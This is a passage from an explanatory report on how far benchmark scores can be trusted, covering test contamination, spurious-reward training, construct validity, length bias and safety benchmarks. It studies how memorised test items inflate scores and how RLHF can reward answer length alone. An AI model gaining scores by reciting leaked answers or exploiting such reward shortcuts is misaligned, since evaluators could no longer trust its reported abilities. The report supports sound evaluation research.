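Without a clean copy of the model, the bank can't measure the 70%. Accuracy on the unexposed questions is a fair substitute only if they are as hard as the exposed ones, and often they aren't. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, were more likely to have a near-duplicate in Olmo 3's training data. If the bank's 30 exposed questions are easy ones that a clean model would answer correctly 85% of the time, the true inflation is 0.6 points, and comparing exposed with unexposed questions gives an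 estimate two and a half times as large.

Scores from an older model that can't have trained on the questions allow a rough correction for difficulty. Suppose the older model scores 80% on the 30 exposed questions and 65% on the other 470, so the exposed ones are 15 points easier for it. The bank's model scores 95% and 70%, a gap of 25 points. Subtracting 15 leaves 10 points for exposure, and multiplying that by *f* gives 0.6 points of inflation again. With only 30 questions, the older model's 80% has a standard error of about seven points, but multiplying by *f* reduces that to 0.4 points of the total score.

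Comparing the two groups can also understate the effect, because training on some of a benchmark's questions may help with the rest. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic. Accuracy rose by 11.5 points on that half and by 6.5 on the other. The whole score rose by nine points, but comparing the halves would attribute only 2.5 of those points to exposure. (Many of these puzzles had already been used in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, which may blur the result.) On the programming test MBPP, training on reworded versions of half the problems raised accuracy by two points on that half and by seven on the unseen half. A comparison within the benchmark misses the gain on unseen questions, whether that gain is counted as inflation or as learning.

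### Twin models with and without the leak

Researchers can measure score inflation directly by training otherwise identical models with different amounts of leaked test data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, did this with MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems from which MATH-500 is drawn. They pre-trained small models on web text that contained between zero and 3,162 copies of the test set. Up to ten copies made little difference to the scores, but about 100 copies raised them to nearly the maximum.

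The models had memorized the text and learned no mathematics from it. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell to those of the uncontaminated models, which were near zero. Randomness in the answers also hurt recitation more than ordinary solving. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about two for models with ten copies or fewer. But the largest model had only 344 million parameters and could solve almost none of the problems without contamination. Scores rose more in larger models for the same number of copies, so 100 copies is not a safe threshold for the bank's model.

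Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tracked the effect of leaked test data through post-training. They started with four open models that had only been pre-trained: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 3 with one and four billion. They trained two copies of each model on another 25 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. For one copy, the test sets of GSM8K (school maths) and MBPP also appeared five times each in the first two billion tokens. Both copies then went through the same clean post-training, either SFT or GRPO, on the official training questions.

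The contaminated copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored higher than the clean copy on GSM8K just after the leak, but its lead shrank with further training. By the end of pre-training, the gap between contaminated and clean copies was close to zero. Post-training widened the gap again, even though it used no test questions. The contaminated copies then led by more than two points on both tests in all but one reported case, and by as much as four. SFT usually produced a larger gap than GRPO.

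To find out whether the contaminated copies had become better at mathematics in general, Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested them on GSMPlus, a set of edited GSM8K questions. They then computed

d = (contaminated − clean score on GSM8K) − (contaminated − clean score on GSMPlus).

If the contaminated copy scores 63% against 60% on GSM8K, and 41% against 40% on GSMPlus, then *d* = 3 − 1 = 2 points. A large *d* means the advantage is mostly confined to the leaked test.

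After SFT, the contaminated copies had an extra advantage only on the leaked tests. After GRPO, they also had an advantage, though a smaller one, on GSMPlus and on HumanEval, a separate programming test. In larger models, *d* was higher after SFT but lower after GRPO, where it became negative. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that GRPO turns some of the leaked material into more general skill. GSMPlus is weak evidence for this, since a model that remembers a GSM8K question can more easily answer an edited version of it. The leaked questions also used the exact prompt of the later evaluation, so they may have taught the models the format as well.

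The gaps are small for tests of this size. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and by the paper's formula the 95% interval for a difference is plus or minus 3.5 to 3.8 points for scores between 30% and 70%. A gap of two or three points on one model could therefore be chance, and the intervals don't include variation between training runs. The consistent direction of nearly all the gaps after post-training is more persuasive. Still, the study covers only one pattern of leakage, two model families and rule-based rewards, in models of at most four billion parameters. SFT also doesn't always restore the effect of a leak. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, SFT on the MATH training set made models that had trained on more than ten copies of the test set worse at predicting the test solutions, apparently because they forgot some of what they had memorized.

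Inflation from pre-training may not cancel out when the bank compares its model before and after tuning. Inflation of two to four points would account for most or all of the bank's gain. However, Kocyigit and Yildirim leaked the entire test sets, so *f* was 100%. If 6% of the questions were exposed and the effect per question were the same, the inflation would be only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

### Completing a question from its beginning

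*Reasoning or Memorization?*, the study that attributed Qwen2.5's gains from random rewards to contamination, offers a way to estimate *f* without the training data by counting the problems that a model can complete word for word from their first part. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" from one MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which asks for how many *n* 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and correctly answered 7.

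These are the shares of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60%:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Qwen often gave the right answer even when the question itself had been cut off. On shortened problems from LiveMathBench, which is newer than both models, Qwen scored 2% and Llama 1%.

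The MATH-500 results are hard to explain without exposure to the test problems. Since models can't reproduce everything they were trained on, the training data for Qwen2.5-Math-7B probably included more than half of these problems. But how much this inflated the score also depends on how many of them the model would have solved anyway, which the completion test can't measure. Qwen2.5-Math is good at mathematics, so it might have solved many of them without exposure.

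### What random rewards reveal

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and rewarded its answers at random, with a 50% probability. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, from 49.4% to 70.8%. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label raised it by 24.1. With random or incorrect rewards, Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse.

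If the gains come from memory, they should disappear on questions that the model has never seen. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tested this with its newly generated arithmetic, built from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. It trained the same Qwen model on 700 expressions of a given length and tested it on another 300. Accurate rewards steadily raised the model's score above the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step expressions and no reliable gain on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones made performance collapse.

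The two experiments differ in more than exposure. Ten-step arithmetic is a narrower task than competition mathematics, and its reward gave partial credit because the model almost never matched the long decimals exactly. A habit that helps with competition problems might be useless for long calculations. The arithmetic results are therefore consistent with memorization but don't rule out other explanations.

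The original study and its critics broadly agree on how a random reward can change a model. GRPO limits how far each update can move a token's probability, typically to 20% either way. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches its upper limit at 0.6, but one at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, so the limit never restricts its rise. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already favours, which, according to *Reasoning or Memorization?*, means memorized answers.

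Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random and wrong rewards largely to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of reasoning in Python code, which it writes but can't run. Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained code. About 61% of those were right, compared with 28% of the others. With random rewards, the share of answers with code rose above 90%. Just making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points. The model also stayed accurate on common benchmark problems with changed numbers, which memorized answers can't explain. But code doesn't explain all of the gain, because rewarding wrong answers still improved accuracy on MATH-500 when the researchers withheld rewards from answers with code.

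The prompt format may have made the starting score of 49.4% too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that wrapping questions in Qwen's official chat template lowered the base models' scores on MATH-500 by roughly 20 to 28 points. Training with random rewards mostly brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to its score without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original study, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had reported starting scores well below the official or standardized ones. In quite a few cases, the trained model was worse than the untrained model under a proper test.

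This explanation doesn't rule out contamination. The score could have started low because of a bad prompt and still risen as high as it did because the model had memorized questions. To guard against the format problem, the bank can test the untuned model with several prompts and use its best score as the baseline.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that either the limit on updates or contamination explains why models improve when trained with random rewards. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved with the limit switched off and could get worse with it on. They argue that strong models benefit because random rewards do less harm when most answers are already correct. A Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 also gained from random rewards, which they take as evidence against contamination. But they acknowledge that both the original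 Llama and R1 showed signs of contamination on MATH-500, so this result can't rule it out.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B for evidence of memorization. During training with wrong rewards, the model became better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text. They did not find this pattern in Llama or on LiveMathBench. They traced the gains mainly to layers 18 to 20 and could raise or lower the effect by adjusting particular neurons there. However, they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question the model had learned to solve by a better method would also count, so the neurons may not be specific to memorization.

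*Probe with Participation Trophies* provides the strongest evidence that random rewards can work without leaked answers. The researchers trained saved checkpoints of OLMo 2 with random rewards and tested them on newly generated school maths problems. One checkpoint started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average, because four of its eight runs reached 59% to 77.5%. In another experiment, they replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%.

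A model can't have memorized the answers to problems that didn't yet exist, but OLMo 2's later training included task-focused data, which may have given it practice on similar problems. The effect also varied widely across 12 checkpoints from the later stage of that training. The average result ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than ten. Testing just one checkpoint could easily have led to the opposite conclusion.

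The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) describes the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. Nobody has measured how much of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards came from memory, format or useful habits. The evidence that Qwen2.5 saw much of MATH-500 remains strong, but it doesn't show that the whole gain is inflation.

### New, rewritten and private questions

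A more direct check is to test the model on comparable questions it can't have seen. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8K by having people write about 1,200 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, and keeping them private. Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions also tended to drop more. This relationship is loose, but it is better evidence of memorization than the drops alone.

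Writing new questions once solves the problem only for a while, so some benchmarks add questions regularly, such as LiveMathBench for mathematics and LiveCodeBench for programming. The questions from May 2025 were new to Qwen2.5, but a model trained in 2026 may well have seen them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that Qwen2.5 showed signs of having memorized parts of LiveCodeBench too. The evaluator has to compare the dates of each question and its source with the cutoff date of the model's training data. *Benchmarking Large Language Models Under Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are no standard criteria for judging benchmarks that change over time.

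Rewriting old questions takes less work than writing new ones. The bank could change the savings question to $2,500 at 3% for five years, or keep the numbers and reword the story. A model that recites the old answer will get the question wrong when the numbers change, as happened in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments. Changing the numbers won't detect a model that learned the method from a leaked worked solution. Rewording the story tests whether the model depends on the original wording, but a model that never saw the original may also fail on an unfamiliar or clumsy sentence. Changing the numbers and the wording separately helps, since the resulting drops in score may have different causes.

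Private questions stay out of training data for longer, but outsiders can't check them for wrong answer keys, which many public benchmarks turned out to contain. Testing a closed model also means sending the questions to the company that runs it, which could then train on them unless it has an agreement with the evaluator that prevents this.

### Why a drop doesn't prove contamination

Suppose the bank writes 500 new questions and its tuned model scores 66% on them, eight points below its 74% on the old ones. The whole drop could come from difficulty:

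| Question set | Share easy | Share hard | Accuracy on easy | Accuracy on hard | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 40% | 90% | 50% | 74% |
| New | 40% | 60% | 90% | 50% | 66% |

The model has the same accuracy on easy questions in both sets, and the same is true for hard questions. Weighting its accuracy on the new set by the old set's shares of easy and hard questions gives 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%, which eliminates the drop. If a drop remained after this correction, contamination would be a more plausible explanation.

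The difficulty labels have to come from a source other than the model under test. GSM1k was built to match GSM8K on how often people solve the problems, how many steps the solutions take and how large the answers are. The bank could have customers or staff attempt a sample from each set, and give the new question writers the same instructions and sources as the original writers. Other models can help too, but only if they haven't seen the old questions. A contaminated model's results would make those questions look too easy, and using those results to correct for difficulty would hide the contamination.

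Clean models can also be used to estimate how much of the drop is due to harder questions. If an older model scores 62% on the old questions and 57% on the new ones, difficulty probably explains five points of the eight-point drop, leaving three. With 500 questions in each set, the standard error of that remainder is about three to four points, so it could easily be chance. Averaging over several older models would help somewhat.

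Even a reliable drop in score on equally hard new questions may have a cause other than contamination. The new questions might cover recent tax rules that the model never learned, or call for a different answer format. A contaminated model can also score just as well on the new questions if training on the old ones taught it the style of both. A benchmark whose creators kept a random half of the questions private avoids most of these problems.

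The bank can run both versions of its model on the new questions and check whether the four-point gain appears there too. This avoids much of the matching problem, because a somewhat harder set matters less when both versions answer the same questions. But each gain has a standard error of about 2.0 points, and the difference between the gains has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The bank would need roughly 14,000 questions in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting 1.5 points of inflation. For a leak that small, searching the training data and applying the formula will usually give a better estimate. New questions are more useful for catching a large leak that the search has missed.

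## Whether the benchmark measures the ability it names

Even if the answer keys are right, the four-point gain is real and the questions were new to the model, the bank is still assuming that a test labelled "personal finance" measures knowledge of personal finance. Psychologists use the word "construct" for the ability or property a test is meant to measure, and a test has construct validity to the degree that its scores support claims about the construct. The bank's kind of assumption is harder to check when the construct is helpfulness or harmlessness, the properties that developers most often use RLHF to improve. Nobody can observe either property directly, and people disagree about what the words mean, so evaluators have to rely on several kinds of indirect evidence.

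### Kinds of evidence

Content validity is how well a test covers the ability it names. A helpful assistant answers clear questions, asks what the user means by unclear ones, and admits when it doesn't know. A helpfulness test with only clear factual questions leaves out most of this. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) raises the same doubt about testing reasoning with mathematical olympiad problems, which may not cover enough of what reasoning involves.

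A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same thing. Suppose the dangerous requests are open in one harmlessness test and hidden in role-play in another. If the two tests rank models very differently, neither score is a safe basis for calling a model harmless in general.

A test has discriminant validity if its results differ from those of tests that measure other things. A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a harmlessness test of only dangerous requests, so the score can't distinguish harmlessness from uselessness. XSTest, a benchmark from 2023, addresses this by including 250 safe requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

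A benchmark has criterion validity if its score predicts something that matters outside the test. For the bank's helpfulness score, that could be the share of customers who solve their problem without phoning a branch.

### What benchmark papers report

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how much of this evidence benchmark creators provide. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

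| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares the benchmark with others like it | 35.2% |
| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Even when papers defined the ability they tested, the reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested. They singled out alignment benchmarks, which often test for properties such as harmlessness. In 61.2% of the papers, the ability combined several others, so a single score could hide a weakness in one of them.

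These percentages describe what the papers report, and whether a paper discusses validity doesn't determine whether its benchmark is valid. The reviewers' judgements varied. Two people coded each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a conference.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark creators:

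1. Define the ability, and measure its parts separately.
2. Control for other skills that affect the score, such as following a strict output format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of relevant tasks.
4. Explain the limitations of any reused dataset.
5. Check for contamination and keep some items private.
6. Report uncertainty and use statistical tests to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
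8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures the ability.

AIME shows why the third recommendation matters. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems have numbers that are easy to handle by hand. A model's AIME score is therefore poor evidence of how well it would handle larger numbers. The review finds GSM8K generally valid as a test of school maths. GSM8K's creators also present it as a test of reasoning, but the problems require reading comprehension too, so a claim about logical reasoning needs more support.

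The seventh recommendation is the easiest for the bank to follow. Its staff can read the questions that the model got wrong and check whether it lacked knowledge of finance or failed for another reason, such as misreading a double negative. If most of the errors have other causes, the test partly measures reading comprehension.

### Narrow coverage and unstable rankings

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to its items, and few people have time to read tens of thousands of items. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for this problem. The user describes a use case in ordinary words. GPT-5 mini writes three sample test questions for it in different formats, and an embedding model finds the most similar items among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-5 mini then removes items that are obviously off topic.

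To check the results, ten people with experience in language processing made 4,260 judgements on 71 uses, with three people rating each item. On a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (relevant), the retrieved items averaged 0.58 and 0.70 in the two groups of uses that people checked in full. The other three groups averaged higher, from 0.74 to 0.96, but there people saw only the ten uses whose results a model judge had rated best. Agreement between raters was low, from 0.10 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance. They mostly disagreed about whether an item was relevant or only partly relevant.

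Diddee and colleagues then looked for gaps in coverage. They took 20 broad tasks, varied one detail of each, and had the model judge count the relevant items. For writing a function, 86.7% of the retrieved items were relevant when the language was Python and 10.0% when it was Go. For debugging, the figure was 86.7% for syntax errors and 26.9% for memory leaks. The individual percentages may not be very accurate, since it is hard to see why these benchmarks would cover Rust (47.8%) better than Java (28.6%). But a simple keyword search also found large differences in coverage.

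A company that writes software in Go should therefore be wary of a general "coding" score, though the score may still be a good guide, since a model that writes good Python may also write good Go. To find out whether such differences matter, one has to compare how different sets of test items rank the same models.

Diddee and colleagues did this with eight models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. For each use, they ranked the models on a benchmark designed for it and on the items that BenchBrowser had found, and compared the rankings by Kendall's τ:

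τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

Eight models make 28 pairs, so τ is 0.5 if 21 pairs keep their order and 7 switch. Small sets of questions produce unstable rankings anyway, so the researchers also measured how well random samples of about the same size from the original benchmark reproduced its full ranking. They left out uses for which people had rated the retrieved items, on average, less than partly relevant.

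The two rankings agreed well for some uses but were unrelated or even reversed for others, although the samples from the original benchmark had given stable rankings. The models that did best on multiple-choice questions about Hindu mythology ranked almost last on retrieved items about Hinduism, which came from HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a text continues. For "solving puzzles", the model had to count coloured objects on a desk in one benchmark and answer a crossword beginner's request for help in another.

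Some of these reversals are due more to the search than to the benchmarks. HellaSwag was never presented as a test of religious knowledge, so its disagreement with a benchmark that does test it isn't evidence against either. The puzzle example is more troubling, because someone could reasonably describe both items as tests of puzzle-solving. The retrieved sets also mixed items with different scoring methods, and a model may do well under one method and badly under another.

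### What alignment benchmarks leave out

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) examined the content of benchmarks that developers use to show that a model is truthful, helpful or safe. They listed eight aspects of how an assistant works with a user. For each aspect, two trained coders gave a benchmark 0 if it didn't measure the aspect, 1 if it measured it partly or incidentally, and 2 if it measured it explicitly. The coders agreed on 92% of the scores in the main audit of 11 benchmarks.

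The table shows results for TruthfulQA, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. In MT-Bench, a language model grades two-turn conversations. Arena-Hard uses difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena.

| Aspect | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying unclear requests | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Letting the user steer the method | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helping the user check the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping track of earlier turns | 0 | 2 | 0 |
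| Building shared understanding | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sharing the work of fixing misunderstandings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adapting to the individual user | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Realistic workflow and oversight | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The audit later added five benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and RewardBench. None of the 16 scored whether an answer helps the user check it, for instance by stating assumptions or giving sources. Only τ-bench got any credit for letting the user steer. It tests agents that use tools to serve simulated customers under a company's rules, and it covered more of the eight aspects than most.

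TruthfulQA can still be a valid test for common falsehoods despite scoring zero on all of these aspects. The zeros weaken broader claims, such as that a higher TruthfulQA score shows the bank's assistant is trustworthy with customers. The choice of benchmarks also affects the results. The sample left out ALCE, a 2023 benchmark that scores how well a model's citations support its answers. Some scores look generous. Arena-Hard got its only point because its prompts came from real users, although the written criterion for that point was a workflow or the use of tools.

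Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested whether the missing aspects vary in practice. They gave three models 15 prompts under each of four system prompts, the standing instructions that a deployer writes. One system prompt told the model to state its assumptions and uncertainty and to suggest ways of checking the answer. On the coders' scale from 0 to 2, it raised Claude Opus 4.7's average for helping users check answers from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under all four system prompts. Claude's gain is unsurprising, since the instruction asked for the behaviour that the coders scored. GPT-4o's result is more informative because it means the bank can't assume that a system prompt will produce the behaviour that the benchmark left out.

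### Longer answers win comparisons

In preference tests, judges choose the better of two answers, but they can favour an answer for its length or layout. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues measured the effect of length on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares each answer with one from a baseline version of GPT-4. They had the baseline model answer the same prompts again, and its win rate against its ordinary answers was 22.9% when told to be brief and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

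They corrected for this with a statistical model of the judge's choices. Leaving out a term for the difficulty of each prompt, it has the form

P(win) = σ(q + bL),

where *q* is the model's advantage in quality, *L* is how much longer its answer is, *b* is how strongly the judge responds to length, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory. Setting *L* to zero gives an estimate of the win rate at equal length. Suppose the bank's tuned model wins 65% of comparisons with the old one, so that q + bL = 0.62. If length accounts for 0.50 of that, only 0.12 is left, and the corrected win rate is 53%. On AlpacaEval, the correction narrowed the range between brief and detailed answers to 41.9% to 51.6%.

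Human voters show a similar tendency. When Chatbot Arena's researchers added length, headings, lists and bold text to their scoring formula in 2024, length had by far the largest effect. GPT-4o mini fell in the corrected ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

Bias towards longer answers matters especially for RLHF, because a reward model trained on biased preferences can pass the bias on to the language model. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone and still got most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had achieved in preference comparisons. A higher helpfulness score in such comparisons is therefore weak evidence that the model has become more helpful.

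A longer answer is sometimes better, though. It may help a customer who asks how a mortgage works, and a correction that treats all the benefit of length as bias will then understate the improvement. As a control, the bank can tell the untuned model to write answers as long as the tuned model's. If the tuned model still wins, it has improved in some way besides length.

### Safety scores that follow general capability

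A safety benchmark may also mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues gave each of many models a single capability score based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then correlated it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, but other safety tests gave different results. On WMDP, which tests for knowledge that could help someone build weapons or malware, more capable models did worse because they had more of that knowledge.

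The correlation also depends on the models compared. "TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" (2021) reported that the largest models were generally the least truthful. Those models had mostly learned to continue text from the web, including its falsehoods, whereas developers trained later chat models to answer accurately.

A high correlation doesn't by itself make a truthfulness test invalid, because a model needs knowledge to tell the truth. But it weakens the claim that a higher score reflects progress on safety in particular. To see whether a safety score *S* adds anything to a capability score *C* in predicting an outcome *O*, such as how rarely customers receive harmful advice, one can compute the partial correlation:

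(r_SO − r_SC × r_CO) / √((1 − r_SC²)(1 − r_CO²)).

Suppose that across many models, the safety score has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. If capability has a correlation of 0.8 with the safety score and 0.6 with the outcome, the partial correlation controlling for capability is (0.50 − 0.48)/0.48, or about 0.04. Someone who already knew the models' capability scores would learn almost nothing more about the outcome from the safety benchmark.

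The bank is comparing two versions of one model, which probably differ less in general capability than two unrelated models would. It can check this by running a general test such as MMLU-Pro before and after tuning. If the safety score rises while the general score stays level, greater capability probably doesn't explain the improvement, but the model may have started refusing more requests. The bank can test for that with safe requests like those in XSTest.

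### When an imperfect proxy is good enough

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that an imperfect test may still rank models correctly. Vishwarupe and colleagues call tests of single answers a useful and often necessary proxy for capability, but one of limited validity for judging how well an assistant will serve its users. *BenchBrowser* gives the reply some support, since model rankings held for several uses. Correcting AlpacaEval for answer length also raised its correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, but both are preference tests, so they may agree partly because they share biases.

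Official guidance lets evaluators use a benchmark as a proxy for an ability if they say so. NIST's draft guidance for automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, was open for comment until March 31, 2026. It advises evaluators to document what each benchmark measures and whether it does so directly or as a proxy, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on that draft and tells evaluators to record whether a benchmark measures the ability directly, is conceptually related to it, or predicts an outcome of interest. It also warns that automated grading can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can score easily, and recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. A second NIST draft, AI 200-2, describes how organizations can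 build evaluations around their own objectives, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

A benchmark that correlates strongly with an ability across many models may still be a poor way to choose between two models with similar scores. Suppose a benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with the quality of real advice across many models, and both have a standard deviation of 15 points. Among models with the same benchmark score, quality then has a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − 0.9²), or about 6.5 points. If two unrelated models differ by four points on the benchmark, the expected difference in quality is 3.6 points, with a standard deviation of about 9.2. Assuming normal distributions, the model with the higher score gives better advice only about 65% of the time, compared with about 97% for a gap of 20 points.

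The bank's two versions share many strengths and weaknesses, so the odds may be better than 65%. But tuning can also change the things that make benchmark scores differ from real quality, as the experiment with rewards for length shows, and a correlation across other companies' models would not reveal that. The bank could learn more from its own checkpoints. Finance staff could grade a few hundred answers from each one without knowing which checkpoint they came from, and the bank could then see whether the checkpoints that gained most on the benchmark also gained most in the staff's grades.

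## Whether the benchmark resembles the actual use

The last of the bank's five premises is that the test resembles the target use. This can be false even if the benchmark is a valid test of personal finance, because customers may need more from the model than the test asks of it. For the bank, the differences might look like this:

| | The benchmark | The bank's chat service |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Mostly simple questions | Mostly disputed charges |
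| Language | Edited English | Half-sentences, some of them in Spanish |
| Conversation | One question, one answer | Several messages |
| Interface | Questions go straight to the model | The bank's app adds instructions and filters |
| Tools | None | Account records and policy documents |
| Users | None, since the test's authors wrote every question | Customers who may omit facts or misread a reply |
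| Errors | Each costs one item | Some cost a minute, others a missed deadline |

Some of these differences can make the actual task easier than the benchmark. For example, a customer who can send a second message can clear up a misunderstanding that would have lost the model a point on the benchmark.

Some differences between the benchmark and the actual use are easy to measure. The bank could translate its 500 questions into Spanish and compare the model's accuracy in the two languages, question by question. It may not find good published figures for its own languages. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a small Finnish trial, reports apparent factual errors in a model's answers, particularly to prompts in Finnish, but does not measure them systematically.

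### The mix of requests

A benchmark's overall score depends on how many questions of each type it contains. To estimate the score for a different mix, the bank can use

score in use = sum over request types of (share of requests of that type × accuracy on it).

Suppose 400 of the 500 benchmark questions are simple, such as "What is an overdraft?", and 100 are about disputed charges. The tuned model answers 85% of the simple questions and 30% of the disputes correctly, so its score is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 30% = 74%. If 60% of customers' requests are about disputes and the rest are simple, its estimated accuracy in actual use is 0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 30% = 52%.

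The mix can also change which version is better:

| Version | Simple questions | Disputes | Score at 80/20 | Score at 40/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 77.5% | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| Tuned | 85% | 30% | 74% | 52% |

Here tuning improved the answers to simple questions but worsened those to disputes. The tuned version is four points better on the benchmark but three points worse in actual use, and it is better overall only if more than about 57% of requests are simple. The three-point loss depends heavily on 100 dispute questions, though, so the bank should test more of them before concluding that tuning did harm.

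Reweighting assumes that the bank knows the mix of requests it will receive and that the test includes every type. Suppose 10% of requests concern the accounts of customers who have died, and the benchmark has no such questions. If the other requests keep the 40/60 mix, the tuned model's score in use could be anywhere from 47% to 57%.

It also assumes that, within each type, the model does as well on real requests as on test questions. This assumption is the most likely to fail, because a benchmark question about a dispute probably gives the date, shop and amount, while a customer may write only "charged twice??". If the model's accuracy on real disputes is 20%, its overall score in use is 46%.

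Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a safety test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless something links the test requests to those made in use. Without such a link, harmful answers could be confined to requests that are very rare in the test and very common in use. Reweighting supplies a link, but only as an assumption.

### How far safety tests are from ordinary requests

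Kaur also measured how closely two widely used safety tests, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble real requests. The tests contain 520 and 400 harmful requests, respectively, that a safe model should refuse. Kaur compared them with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. One comparison used the words in each prompt, weighting rarer words more heavily, and the other used embeddings.

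The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by words and 0.19 by embeddings. Their similarity to the real queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055. On two other measures, which compare whole collections, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so they can hardly serve as two samples of the same real traffic.

The tests may still suit their purpose despite these figures. Kaur points out that the real queries came from ordinary use, so an adversarial test could be far from them but close to the requests that attackers send. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this. Some of the distance is also unsurprising, since chatbot users ask about so many subjects that even two real queries picked at random would have little in common.

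The bank could compare its benchmark with its customers' messages in the same way. A list of the messages with no close match in the benchmark would be more useful than the average similarity, because those messages may be types of request the test leaves out. Even a close match doesn't guarantee the same accuracy, since two disputes described in nearly the same words may fall under different rules.

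### The same model behind a chat window

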